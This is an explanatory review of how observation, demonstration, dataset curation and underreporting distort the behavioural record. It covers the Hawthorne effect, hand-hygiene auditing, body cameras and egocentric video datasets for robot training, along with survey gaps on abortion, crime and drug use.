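Unedited uploads are the most likely place on YouTube to find waiting and repeated attempts. Recordings of friends playing video games may be especially useful because players often fail at the same task many times in one session, though losing a game has much smaller consequences than most failures in life. Egocentric video, recorded by a camera that the person wears, could capture more of what happens at home. Writing may still be the better source for forgotten chores and missed appointments, since people often write about being late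 but rarely film it.

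## How does being watched or recorded change what people do?

Even a complete, unedited video of someone's evening would mislead if the person behaved differently because of the camera. This effect, called reactivity, varies widely in size. In some studies, people engage in the behavior being studied more than twice as often when someone is watching, while in others researchers can't detect any change.

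### The Hawthorne factory

Researchers often call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there tested whether better lighting made workers more productive. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) analyzed data from the lighting experiments that most scholars thought no longer existed, which they had found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. They concluded that the famous pattern is fictional. Every change in lighting took effect on a Monday, and output rose sharply on those Mondays. But it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low.

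Another pattern looks more like reactivity. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, even after Levitt and List allowed for long-term trends and the amount of light. But this result depends mainly on one room, where the experiments continued after they had stopped in two others. The difference disappeared once Levitt and List also allowed for what was happening in each room in each month, so output in that room may have been rising for some other reason.

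*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 later studies designed to measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind. In eight studies where people knew they were being observed or studied, the odds that they would do the behavior in question were 21% higher (a combined odds ratio of 1.21). With that increase, if half of a group would do something unobserved, about 55% would do it when observed. But the studies differed so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular case, and McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect.

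Taking part in research can also change behavior in every group in an experiment, and comparing the groups won't reveal this. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) say they became interested in the effect after their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccinations rose both with and without the posters, while public health data showed a decrease.

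### An auditor in the hallway

The clearest evidence comes from hospitals, where auditors on the wards record how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) compared staff behavior with and without an auditor in sight. For eight months, an electronic system in two hospital units logged every use of soap and hand rub and tracked where the auditors were.

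Dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, while those out of sight at the same time recorded 1.48. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors arrived, so any tendency to visit busy hallways can't explain the difference. The rate inside patient rooms did not change significantly. The auditors' presence therefore made staff more careful only where an auditor was visible.

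Researchers have made similar comparisons at other hospitals. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, studied two transplant wards, and Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a Brazilian unit where sensors also detected when staff should have cleaned their hands. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites another comparison, by Hagel and colleagues.

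| Study | Electronic measure | Unobserved | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues | Uses per dispenser per hour | 1.48 | 3.75 |
| Vaisman and colleagues | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 3.98 | 9.86 |
| Hagel and colleagues | Uses per hour | 8 | 21 |
| Rahe and colleagues | Uses per patient per hour | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| *Comparing human to electronic observers* | Share of required occasions (%) | 40.3 | 70.6 |

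The effect is not always this large. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies and found effects ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%.

This range makes it hard to correct an auditor's figures. In the German unit, the auditor recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. Rahe and colleagues cut this by 24% to allow for the auditor's presence, giving an estimate of 53%. But the drop from 3.9 uses to 2.6 in their data is a third, which would put the real figure closer to 47%. The correction may also depend on who is watching. The auditor in this study was a student, while a well-known hygiene specialist who had audited the same unit over the years consistently recorded 80% to 85%.

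### Cameras on police officers

The first randomized trial of police body cameras covered nearly 1,000 officer shifts and found sharp falls in both the use of force and complaints from the public, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (2015). Later trials had mixed results, and at some sites officers with cameras used more force.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, ran a much larger trial with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. They gave cameras to about half of the officers, chosen at random, and followed both groups for at least seven months. The officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

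The cameras had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a margin of error from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints also rose slightly, but chance could easily explain the increase.

Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so the cameras could have changed both groups' behavior, hiding the effect when the groups were compared. Yokum and colleagues checked for this and found no change in either group after the cameras arrived. They also considered whether bystanders' phones had already changed how officers behaved, so the new cameras had no further effect. But the new cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are likely to be recording.

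Reporting bias could affect the result, because the figures for force come from the officers' own reports. An officer with a camera might use less force but report a larger share of it, knowing that the video could expose an omission, and the two changes could cancel out. This is less likely to explain the whole result, since complaints, which come from the public, did not fall either.

The trial measured the effect of adding a camera when the person dealing with the officer was already watching, so it doesn't show that police behave the same way when nobody can see them. In the hospital hallways, by contrast, the auditor may have been the only person checking whether staff cleaned their hands.

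### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists think people are so sensitive to observation that even a picture of eyes can change their behavior. In an early study, staff and visitors in a university tea room paid more into an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. If pictures reliably had this effect, almost any visible camera should too.

Reviews that combine many such experiments disagree. Northover, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes two analyses of generosity she and colleagues did. Many of the experiments used the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to share with another. Neither analysis found that eyes significantly increased how much people gave or how many people gave something. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments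 and found that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behavior by 35%.

*How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Ruibing Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest review, combined 216 results from 91 articles and found a small overall effect, about an eighth of a standard deviation. It found no significant difference between types of behavior, which gives little support to the explanation that eyes deter bad behavior without encouraging good behavior.

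Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, failed to replicate the watching eyes effect. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that failures in laboratory games don't settle whether the effect occurs in the real-life settings where he and others have tested it. That is a fair point, but an effect that depends so much on the setting is a poor basis for predicting how people will react to a camera.

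Findings about real observers are more consistent. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* found that images of eyes had no effect on giving, but it cites several earlier studies in which people were more generous when they knew their choices would be public. Anonymous choices in a sharing game are therefore better evidence of what people do when their reputation isn't at stake.

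### Do people get used to it?

Reactivity can end because the observer leaves or because people get used to being observed. Researchers call the second process habituation, and anyone hoping to record natural behavior by leaving a camera running relies on it.

Hand hygiene studies mostly show what happens after the observer leaves. Vaisman and colleagues found no effect more than an hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, hand cleaning returned to its earlier level as soon as each session ended. These results don't show whether staff would have relaxed if the auditor had stayed for a month.

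There is less evidence on whether people get used to being watched. Northover cites an experiment in which pictures of eyes made people more generous only if they saw the pictures briefly. Yokum and colleagues suggest that police officers may have stopped noticing their cameras, but a seven-month average can't show whether the effect faded or never existed.

The German dispensers had been logging every use for months before the study began, and staff had received feedback based on the unit's consumption. Yet when no auditor was there, staff cleaned their hands on only about half of the occasions when they should have, but they reacted immediately to a student with a checklist. Either they had got used to the log or it had never bothered them, perhaps because it didn't identify anyone.

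Some recording devices are designed to be easy to forget. The psychologist Matthias Mehl's Electronically Activated Recorder is a small audio recorder that people carry through the day. It captures short stretches of sound at intervals, and the wearer can't tell when it is recording. Wearers therefore can't perform only for the recorded moments, but they could still be more careful all day. A camera is harder to forget if other people keep noticing it, a particular problem for egocentric video.

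### When observation matters most

People are more likely to change their behavior if they know what the observer wants to see. Hospital staff, for example, know they are supposed to clean their hands. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that the gap in hand cleaning between open and secret observation was 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points after a standard list of five occasions for hand cleaning came into use. The clearer standard may have widened the gap, although the studies also took place in different hospitals.

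The expected consequences of being watched probably matter too. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the plan for a new trial, explains that cameras should deter people by making punishment more likely. If so, a camera will have little effect on people who doubt that anyone will watch the footage. The higher scores that the hygiene specialist recorded also fit this explanation, since staff may care more about a specialist's opinion than a student's.

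People must also be aware of the observer, which would explain why hand cleaning rose in the hallways but not in the patient rooms. And they must be able to control the behavior. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance among the factors that influence the effect, along with low initial compliance and many opportunities to comply. Pressing a dispenser takes a second, but an officer may have to decide whether to use force during a struggle, with little attention to spare for the camera.

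In the German study, observation increased how often staff cleaned their hands but had almost no effect on how much liquid they used each time, which averaged 2.91 milliliters with the auditor there and 2.81 without. Rahe and colleagues think that pressing the lever two or three times had become automatic. Another possible reason is that the auditor was recording whether staff cleaned their hands, not how much liquid they used.

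These conditions come mostly from comparing different studies, so they are rough guides. McCambridge and colleagues note that the usual explanation, that people conform to what they think researchers expect, fits many studies that found an effect but also many that didn't. Still, the conditions suggest which parts of a video to trust. Someone cooking on camera is more likely than usual to wash the vegetables and less likely to lick the spoon, but will probably hold the knife as usual.

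Behavior that changes under observation can also be good evidence of a norm. The German staff cleaned their hands more often as soon as the auditor arrived, so they already knew what they were supposed to do.

### Showing and doing

People also change what they do when they want a viewer to learn something. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner will cook it efficiently, but someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing their hands after touching the raw meat, to show that it matters.

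Their first experiment used a gridworld, in which a person moves from square to square. Sixty people played, and each round had a reward at one of three marked locations. Half earned a bonus for reaching the reward. The other half were showing a partner where it was. The partner saw their path without knowing the reward's location, then did the task, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. Some routes made the destination obvious early, while others could have led to more than one location until the last few steps. In sets of three rounds, people who were showing took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

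In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People doing the task took a short, safe route to the goal. People demonstrating it walked over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between safe tiles. A viewer can learn from these detours which colors are safe, even though they look like bad planning.

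Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in three steps. The first describes a person who is only doing the task, using the noisily rational choice model. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and a larger λ means more random choices. The second step describes an observer who sees a path and uses Bayes' rule to work out which rewards would explain it:

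P(rewards | path) ∝ P(path | rewards) × P(rewards)

In the third step, a teacher anticipates the observer's reasoning and chooses each path with probability proportional to P(rewards | path)^α, evaluated at the true rewards. As α increases, the teacher more strongly prefers the path that most clearly reveals those rewards.

Detours like these can make the record more useful for learning values. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the point values more accurately from people showing the task than from people doing it, even though it treated both groups as just doing the task. But the demonstrators' paths would be a poor guide to how people normally cross the grid. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe demonstration as adding a message to an ordinary act, so that a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration can carry meaning.

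### Mistaking one for the other

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a learner misjudges whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. It watches a person choose between two equally good routes, one over grass and one over pavement.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% chance to grass being allowed. A person who is just walking will take each route half the time if grass is allowed, and will always take the pavement if it isn't. A person who is teaching will always take the grass if it is allowed, because that makes the rule clear.

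The robot then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is simply walking, the chance that grass is allowed falls to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

If the person is teaching but the robot assumes they are only walking, it will be less certain than it could be, though it will still lean toward the right answer. If the person is only walking but the robot treats the walk as a lesson, it may rule out grass because the person happened to choose the pavement.

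Milli and Dragan prove that if a person and a robot share the same goal, then on any task, a robot that mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching does no better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior. The proof compares each mistake with the case in which the person is simply acting and the robot knows it. If the person switches to teaching, the result is at least as good, because the teaching is designed for a robot that assumes the person is simply acting. If the robot instead switches to expecting a lesson, the result is no better, because the robot was already responding in the best way to a person who isn't teaching.

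The researchers then tested both kinds of robot on the paths people had taken across the colored tiles. As the proof predicts, treating people who were only doing the task as teachers gave worse results than the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot designed for teachers did no better than the other, scoring slightly lower.

Part of the reason is that people vary in how they teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching dropped to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The first robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so people must also differ from the teaching model in ways the simulation left out.

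Online videos often mix actions done for the camera with actions the person would do anyway, even in the same clip. A cook may hold a jar up to the camera so that viewers can read the label, then stir the sauce as she would on any other night. A system that treats the whole clip as ordinary cooking might infer that she likes to hold up jars when she cooks. If it instead treats the whole clip as a lesson, it might infer that the recipe requires a wooden spoon, when she used that spoon only because it was nearest.

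The proof also doesn't cover people who want to give a false impression. A teacher and a learner both benefit when the learner reaches the right conclusion, but someone who sets the table only for the camera may want viewers to think she does it every night.

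## Does unscripted first-person video give a truer record?

People who film themselves for an audience can wait to see how dinner turns out before deciding whether to post it. In unscripted first-person video, the wearer turns the camera on before anyone knows whether the moment will be interesting, so the recording keeps the wait for the water to boil, the search for a lid and the second attempt at the omelet. This removes one kind of selection, the choice of which finished moments are worth showing, but someone still chooses who wears the camera, when they put it on and what to cut before release.

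### Three days in the kitchen

EPIC-KITCHENS, an early large dataset of this kind, comes close to a complete record of one room. In *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked 32 volunteers to wear a head-mounted camera during every visit to their kitchen for three consecutive days, recording from just before they entered until just before they left. The volunteers were unpaid and had no list of tasks. They recorded 55 hours of video, an average of 1.7 hours each. According to *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a later version has 100 hours from 37 people.

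In scripted home videos such as those in Charades, people do one step after another. Damen and colleagues wanted to record what scripts leave out, such as washing a few dishes while something cooks, hunting for an item or changing one's mind. Their volunteers also had no chance to cut the footage tightly the way vloggers do.

The project's rules still excluded much of what happens in kitchens. Damen and colleagues asked the volunteers to be alone, so the videos could not show a parent snapping at a child or two people cooking together. The volunteers also took down mirrors and portraits to hide their identity, and they stopped recording when they left the room, even if food was still cooking. Of the 32 volunteers, 31 lived in Bristol, Toronto or Catania, the cities where the researchers worked.

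Before each recording, the volunteers checked that their outstretched hands would appear near the middle of the picture, which must have reminded them of the camera. The dataset has no record of the same people cooking without a camera, so it can't show how much the camera changed their behavior.

Reporting bias returned when the volunteers watched their own videos and named their actions aloud, giving 39,596 descriptions, or one for every 4.9 seconds. Damen and colleagues noticed that people mentioned opening things more often than closing them, because by then their attention had moved on to the next goal. People close nearly every fridge they open, and the camera recorded both actions. A model trained only on the footage has evidence of both, but one trained to match footage with descriptions also learns from text that underreports closing.

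### From one room to a whole week

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the rest of the day, with 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, who wore a camera for one to ten hours at a time. The 14 research teams recruited them through word of mouth, advertisements and notices on community bulletin boards. Some teams looked for bakers, carpenters or mechanics because their work is visually interesting.

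The teams mostly let people choose their own activities, but they recruited participants whose days would cover a wide range of activities. At five sites, they also asked people to take part in social activities, such as games, to get footage of conversation.

Grauman and colleagues list several remaining biases. Most camera wearers lived in cities or college towns. Because of the pandemic, the videos show a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts, and few large public events. They also tend to show the more active parts of the day, because the battery can't last all day and wearers have little reason to use it up filming rest.

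Privacy rules also kept some behavior out of the record. Wearers could review and delete footage, and the teams' general policy was to avoid sensitive places and activities. Filming usually required either the consent of everyone present or a public place, with faces blurred. Participants agreed to leave faces unblurred in only 612 of the 3,670 hours, so in most of the footage a model can't learn much from the expressions of people the wearer talks to.

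*EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded far more of each person's life. Six volunteers lived together for a week in a rented house, wearing camera glasses that also recorded sound. After removing some footage, the researchers had 266 hours, or about 44 hours per person, roughly a quarter of the week's 168 hours.

The week was hardly typical. Yang and colleagues asked the six to organize an Earth Day party, so they held meetings, rehearsed a dance and decorated their rooms. When someone spent a long time lying down and watching TikTok, the researchers gently encouraged them to do something more meaningful. Every three hours, staff collected the glasses for about an hour to copy the video, while the volunteers had to stay in their rooms and rest or do things that didn't matter to the story. The footage therefore understates how much these people rested.

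Some unplanned events still occurred. A dog bit one of the volunteers, who then had to get vaccinated. The researchers blurred faces and private information on screens. They also muted sensitive conversations, which are the most important parts for a study of what people say to each other in private.

A longer project doesn't necessarily record more of each day. *EgoMonth* (2026) covers 20 people over periods of 20 to 120 days but has only 301 hours of video. That is an average of about 15 hours per person, or at most about 45 minutes a day.

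Some "unscripted" video also comes from projects that never aimed to record ordinary life. For *Ego-Exo4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) had 740 people perform skilled activities such as dancing, playing soccer, cooking and repairing bikes, filmed by a first-person camera and four or five more on tripods around them. Nobody dictated their movements, and they ranged from novices to experts, so the videos should contain plenty of mistakes. But as with Charades, the organizers chose the activities, so the videos don't show how often people dance in ordinary life.

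### Factories and paid chores

Since 2025, the largest egocentric datasets have been made to train robots. Build AI released Egocentric-10K, with 10,000 hours of factory work, and then Egocentric-100K, with about 100,000 hours of manual labor. *Zeva-Ego* (2026), a robotics project, used 4,439 hours of Egocentric-10K, sampled by task.

Factory video avoids one problem with filming at home, since workers would be doing the same job that day without the camera. But they may have little say over being recorded. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out cameras in a textile factory in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there six days a week for $90 a month, was wearing a camera for the third time and said nobody had told her what it was for. Researchers could instead build a setting for the purpose, as in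 *IndEgo* (2025), which has 197 hours of scripted and unscripted work in a dedicated industrial facility.

A worker can't perform for a robot she doesn't know about, but if she receives a camera without an explanation, she may reasonably suspect that management is checking her speed. Hiding the purpose therefore doesn't make the recording natural. The footage also shows what she does for a wage, which may have little to do with what she would choose to do.

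Companies buy video of housework too. AI companies pay men and women across India to record themselves doing domestic jobs (Hadid 2026, *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*). A staffing app usually known for line cooks also pays people to film themselves doing chores (Komando 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*). The startup Memories.ai has a platform for gig workers who make first-person videos, and says its customers include three leading AI labs (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). The industry is also recruiting on a large scale in China (Zhou 2026, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*).

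### Are paid chores staged?

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detail about what such a company requests and what it throws away. It describes a first release of 10,124 hours, for which the company Hub Labs paid 12,227 people to record their work with a phone worn on the head. Workplaces and trades done in homes account for 83% of the hours, and household tasks for the rest.

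Amirian and colleagues say there were no staged recording sessions. People used their own tools in their own homes and workplaces, with the usual clutter and lighting, but the company named the task that each person was to record. A barber would have cut hair anyway, but people might not have done some of the household tasks without being asked. For example, ninety-six people supplied 275 clips of changing a spare tire, and it is unlikely that they all had a flat. Some probably took off a good wheel because the task was on offer, so their movements could be natural even though the event would not have happened without the request.

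The company then used software to remove much of what an always-on camera is supposed to preserve. It kept only the segments in which the person's hands were performing the named task, and cut every long stretch without hands in view. The company estimates that the released video is on task 96.9% of the time. Footage of a plumber stopping to think with his hands in his pockets, or giving up and calling a colleague, would probably be cut. Contributors also have a reason to keep their hands busy if they are paid only for footage that passes.

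Other rules removed children, other people's faces, readable documents and screens, and all sound. The company also excluded care tasks performed on another person. Software sorted the remaining video into 18 groups of skills, and the group for human interaction and handing things over contains 0.1 hours out of 10,124. The rules sensibly protect bystanders, and a robot doesn't need to see faces to sew, but they leave a record of working life with almost no dealings between people, which are among the best evidence of what people value.

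Finally, the company adjusted the number of hours for each task so that none would dominate. Assembling flat-pack furniture, replacing bulbs and batteries, repotting plants, and deep-cleaning sofas, mattresses or rugs each have about 69 hours. Amirian and colleagues warn that these shares do not reflect how often the tasks occur in the world.

The number of hours in a dataset also says little about how much of anyone's life it covers. The table counts only first-person footage.

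| Dataset | Wearers | Hours | Average hours per wearer | What the wearers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS (2018) | 32 | 55 | 1.7 | Every kitchen visit for three days |
| Ego4D | 931 | 3,670 | 3.9 | Mostly activities of their own choice |
| Ego-Exo4D | 740 | 221 | 0.3 | A requested skill |
| EgoLife | 6 | 266 | 44.3 | A shared week spent preparing a party |
| EgoMonth | 20 | 301 | 15 | Parts of daily life over 20 to 120 days |
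| Egocentric-10K | Not reported | 10,000 | 4.7 | Factory work |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 12,227 | 10,124 | 0.8 | A named task, usually at work |

HubEgo-100K has the most people, but half of them contributed less than 22 minutes of video each. That is enough to show how someone lays bricks, but not whether they skip lunch, help a slower colleague or go home early.

### Comparison with time-use surveys

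In time-use surveys, people report how they spent a day, so the surveys offer an independent check on the mix of activities in a dataset. Grauman and colleagues consulted the American survey when planning Ego4D, but they used it to decide which kinds of activity to cover, not how many hours of each to include.

*The Visual Experience Dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024) is smaller but allows a closer comparison. It contains 717 recordings from 56 people, each 1 to 73 minutes long, made to study what people see in daily life. The recordings cover 12 of the survey's 16 main categories of activity, including housework, caring for others, eating and travel.

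Including an activity is a much weaker test than recording it in proportion to the time people spend on it, though. In the survey, Americans spend over three hours a day on sedentary entertainment such as television and computer games. Greene and colleagues deliberately underrepresented this because hours of it look much the same. They also limited paid work to ordinary office computing, since some jobs can't be filmed for privacy or safety reasons.

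The resulting recordings heavily overrepresent physical activity. Of the 629 recordings that Greene and colleagues classified by activity level, 407 show walking, sports or something else active, and 278 took place outdoors. To study how eye movements vary from one walk to the next, the researchers asked 12 people to walk around the same pond once or twice a week for a year. These walks account for 135 of the 717 recordings, so counting recordings would greatly overstate how common such walks are in American life.

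Greene and colleagues also report that wearers chose what to record in consultation with the researchers, could pause the camera, and could delete anything afterward. The universities' ethics boards disallowed 116 of the project's original 968 recordings. Because campuses were closed to outsiders when the project began, many recordings came from the researchers, their trainees and the people they were living or socializing with.

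So first-person video can correct for the choice of interesting moments within a recording, but these projects did not produce a representative mix of activities. That would require a random sample of people wearing cameras at randomly chosen times, and a count of how often they refused. None of the collections in the table did this.

### Better training data for what?

Models trained on egocentric video sometimes do better than models trained on web images, but that doesn't show that the video is a truer record. In one of several comparisons that Amirian and colleagues review, a robot's success rate rose from 34% to 42% when its vision system was trained on Ego4D instead of ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the internet. The two sources differ in viewpoint and motion as well as in how people selected them, and any of these differences could have helped.

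In another study in their review, Dasari and colleagues found that ImageNet and two collections of internet video were competitive with Ego4D. On that evidence, first-person footage has no clear advantage over well-chosen web data, at least for teaching robots to handle objects.

The dull stretches may even do harm. Long and colleagues trained a robot's control system on robot recordings together with raw Ego4D video, and the robot did slightly worse than with robot recordings alone. When they kept only the clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, 975 of 3,976 hours, it did slightly better than with robot recordings alone. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but they are consistent with filtering the video, as HubEgo-100K does. Unskilled demonstrators can be a problem too. In an older experiment, a robot learned less from 300 demonstrations by six people of varying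 ability than from 200 by one experienced person.

These experiments measured whether a robot completes a task, and a robot can fold towels well without data on how often people fold them. They therefore don't test whether egocentric video gives a better picture of human life. They do suggest that robot developers, who now pay for the largest collections, have good reasons to remove idleness and fumbling. Anyone who wants to study ordinary behavior would need the unfiltered footage, and the company behind HubEgo-100K has not released what it removed.

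### What the camera can't see

A camera on someone's head records what is in front of them, so it almost never shows their face. Two people washing dishes may produce nearly identical video even if one is content and the other is furious. Sound would often help to tell them apart, but only 2,535 of Ego4D's 3,670 hours have it.

Eye tracking reveals a little more about what people are considering. If a cook looks at the rice before taking the pasta, she may have thought about making rice or only been searching for the pasta. Greene and colleagues tracked the wearers' eyes, but could calibrate the tracking for only 548 of their 717 recordings.

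Researchers can also ask camera wearers what they were doing. Damen and colleagues had their volunteers describe the goal of each recording in one sentence, and the wearers in Ego-Exo4D described their own actions. Such accounts can explain otherwise puzzling movements, but the wearers again choose what to mention.

The options a person rejected are even harder to recover, because most of them never appear on camera. Inferring what someone values from a choice requires knowing what else they could have done. Even a complete video of a nurse cooking pasta after work will look the same whether she likes cooking or can't afford takeout.

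## How much private, stigmatized and illegal behavior is missing?

The people who wore cameras for Ego4D could delete footage before anyone else watched it, and nobody can say what they cut. For most hidden behavior, the amount missing is also unknown, because there is no second source to compare the record with. Abortion, crime and drug use are partial exceptions, because researchers have compared what people disclose about them with clinic counts, confidential interviews and chemical tests.

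These comparisons show how much people hold back even when promised confidentiality, which a public web page doesn't offer. They involve surveys and police records, so they don't measure what is missing from a web crawl.

### Abortions missing from surveys

*Abortion Reporting in the United States* (Lindberg, Kost and colleagues, 2020) compared three national surveys with a census of abortion providers by the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organization. The largest survey, the National Survey of Family Growth, interviewed 23,579 women between 2006 and 2015. The women told interviewers about 40% of the abortions expected from the provider counts for the previous five years. When they also answered on a computer, hearing the questions through earphones, they reported 72%.

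The survey matched the size of the population, and women reported 107% of the official number of births, so it had not simply missed the women who had abortions. The provider census misses about 4% of abortions, so the true shares are slightly lower than 40% and 72%.

Privacy can't be the whole explanation. In the other two surveys, women answered the abortion questions only on a computer, yet they reported just 30% and 31% of abortions. One of these surveys left out recent immigrants, but excluding all foreign-born women from both sides of the comparison raised its figure only to 33%. The form of the question may matter more. Both surveys asked for each pregnancy and its date, while the computer section of the first survey asked only for the number of abortions in the past five years. Lindberg and colleagues cite British and French surveys in which a direct question also produced more reports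 than a full pregnancy history. But when asked only for a number, some women may include an abortion from six years ago.

Some groups underreport more than others, so a researcher can't correct the data by multiplying every group's count by the same number. In the face-to-face interviews, Catholic women reported 29% of their abortions and women with no religion reported 47%. If the two groups had abortions equally often, the survey would show Catholics having 38% fewer.

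Unreported abortions also make pregnancy data incomplete. Desai, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Abortion Underreporting on Pregnancy Data and Related Research*, estimated that 18% of pregnancies ended in abortion. Because six in ten of those abortions went unreported, almost 11% of all pregnancies were missing from the data. According to *Randomized experimental testing of new survey approaches to improve abortion reporting*, the missing share was 18% among unmarried women and among Black women, and the survey's organizers discourage researchers from using its abortion data.

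Government counts were incomplete too. CDC's *Abortion Surveillance* reported that its totals for 2006 to 2015 were 68% to 71% of Guttmacher's, partly because states submit data voluntarily. The provider census may become a weaker check. Isaac Maddow-Zimet, one of Lindberg's co-authors, told The 19th (2023) that he expected measurement to get harder after *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Women now risk more by disclosing an abortion, and more abortions take place outside clinics, where they are difficult to count.

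### Crimes the police never hear about

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks Americans aged 12 and over about crimes against them in the previous six months, whether or not anyone called the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that police learned of 48% of the violent crimes and 30% of the property crimes. Victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, doubt that the police would help, or think the matter is personal or too trivial. Leaving out a crime because it seems trivial has little to do with stigma and resembles the ordinary reporting bias of bloggers who don't mention a scratched arm.

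In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sponsors the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), gave half the sample a new set of questions. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) includes the results for that year.

| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 (%) | Reported to police, 2024 (%) | Estimated crimes in 2024, old questions | Estimated crimes in 2024, new questions |
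|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46 | 24 | 561,000 | 911,000 |
| Robbery | 42 | 73 | 642,000 | 626,000 |
| Aggravated assault | 57 | 69 | 1,342,000 | 1,297,000 |
| Simple assault | 41 | 40 | 4,127,000 | 5,373,000 |
| Car theft | 72 | 75 | 841,000 | 1,191,000 |

The figures for rape and robbery probably overstate how much victims' reporting habits changed in one year. The 2024 percentages come from only half the usual sample, and few people in any sample have been raped or robbed in the past six months. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, warns that the small sample and low response rate make it difficult to draw conclusions about trends. The latest figure for rape is 24%, but it is safer to say "between a quarter and a half".

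The new survey questions recorded 62% more rapes and sexual assaults than the old ones, and about the same number of robberies. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the gap was generally greater for crimes that people tend not to report. Car theft is an exception, because its count was 42% higher even though most victims call the police. So the old survey, which researchers used to estimate how much crime is missing from police records, also missed many crimes. If none of the additional rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police, the share reported in 2024 would fall from 24% to about 15%.

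Truman and Tapp estimate from survey data that there were 2.16 million violent crimes in 2025, excluding simple assault. FBI data show 1.12 million, according to WYDaily (2026). That is about half as many, but the comparison is rough. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) explains that the police figures include homicide, and that analysts drop simple assault from the survey to bring the definitions closer together. The survey also missed many people. In 2025, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of the eligible people in those households responded, so it covered about 41% of the people it was meant to cover.

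### Drug use in hair and sewage

Hair stores traces of many drugs, and the three centimeters nearest the scalp cover roughly the past three months. In *When Substance Use Is Underreported*, Steinhoff, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) tested the hair of 1,002 people in Zurich, aged about 20, who had also reported their drug use on a computer. For most illegal drugs, the self-reported figures were 30% to 60% lower than those from the hair tests.

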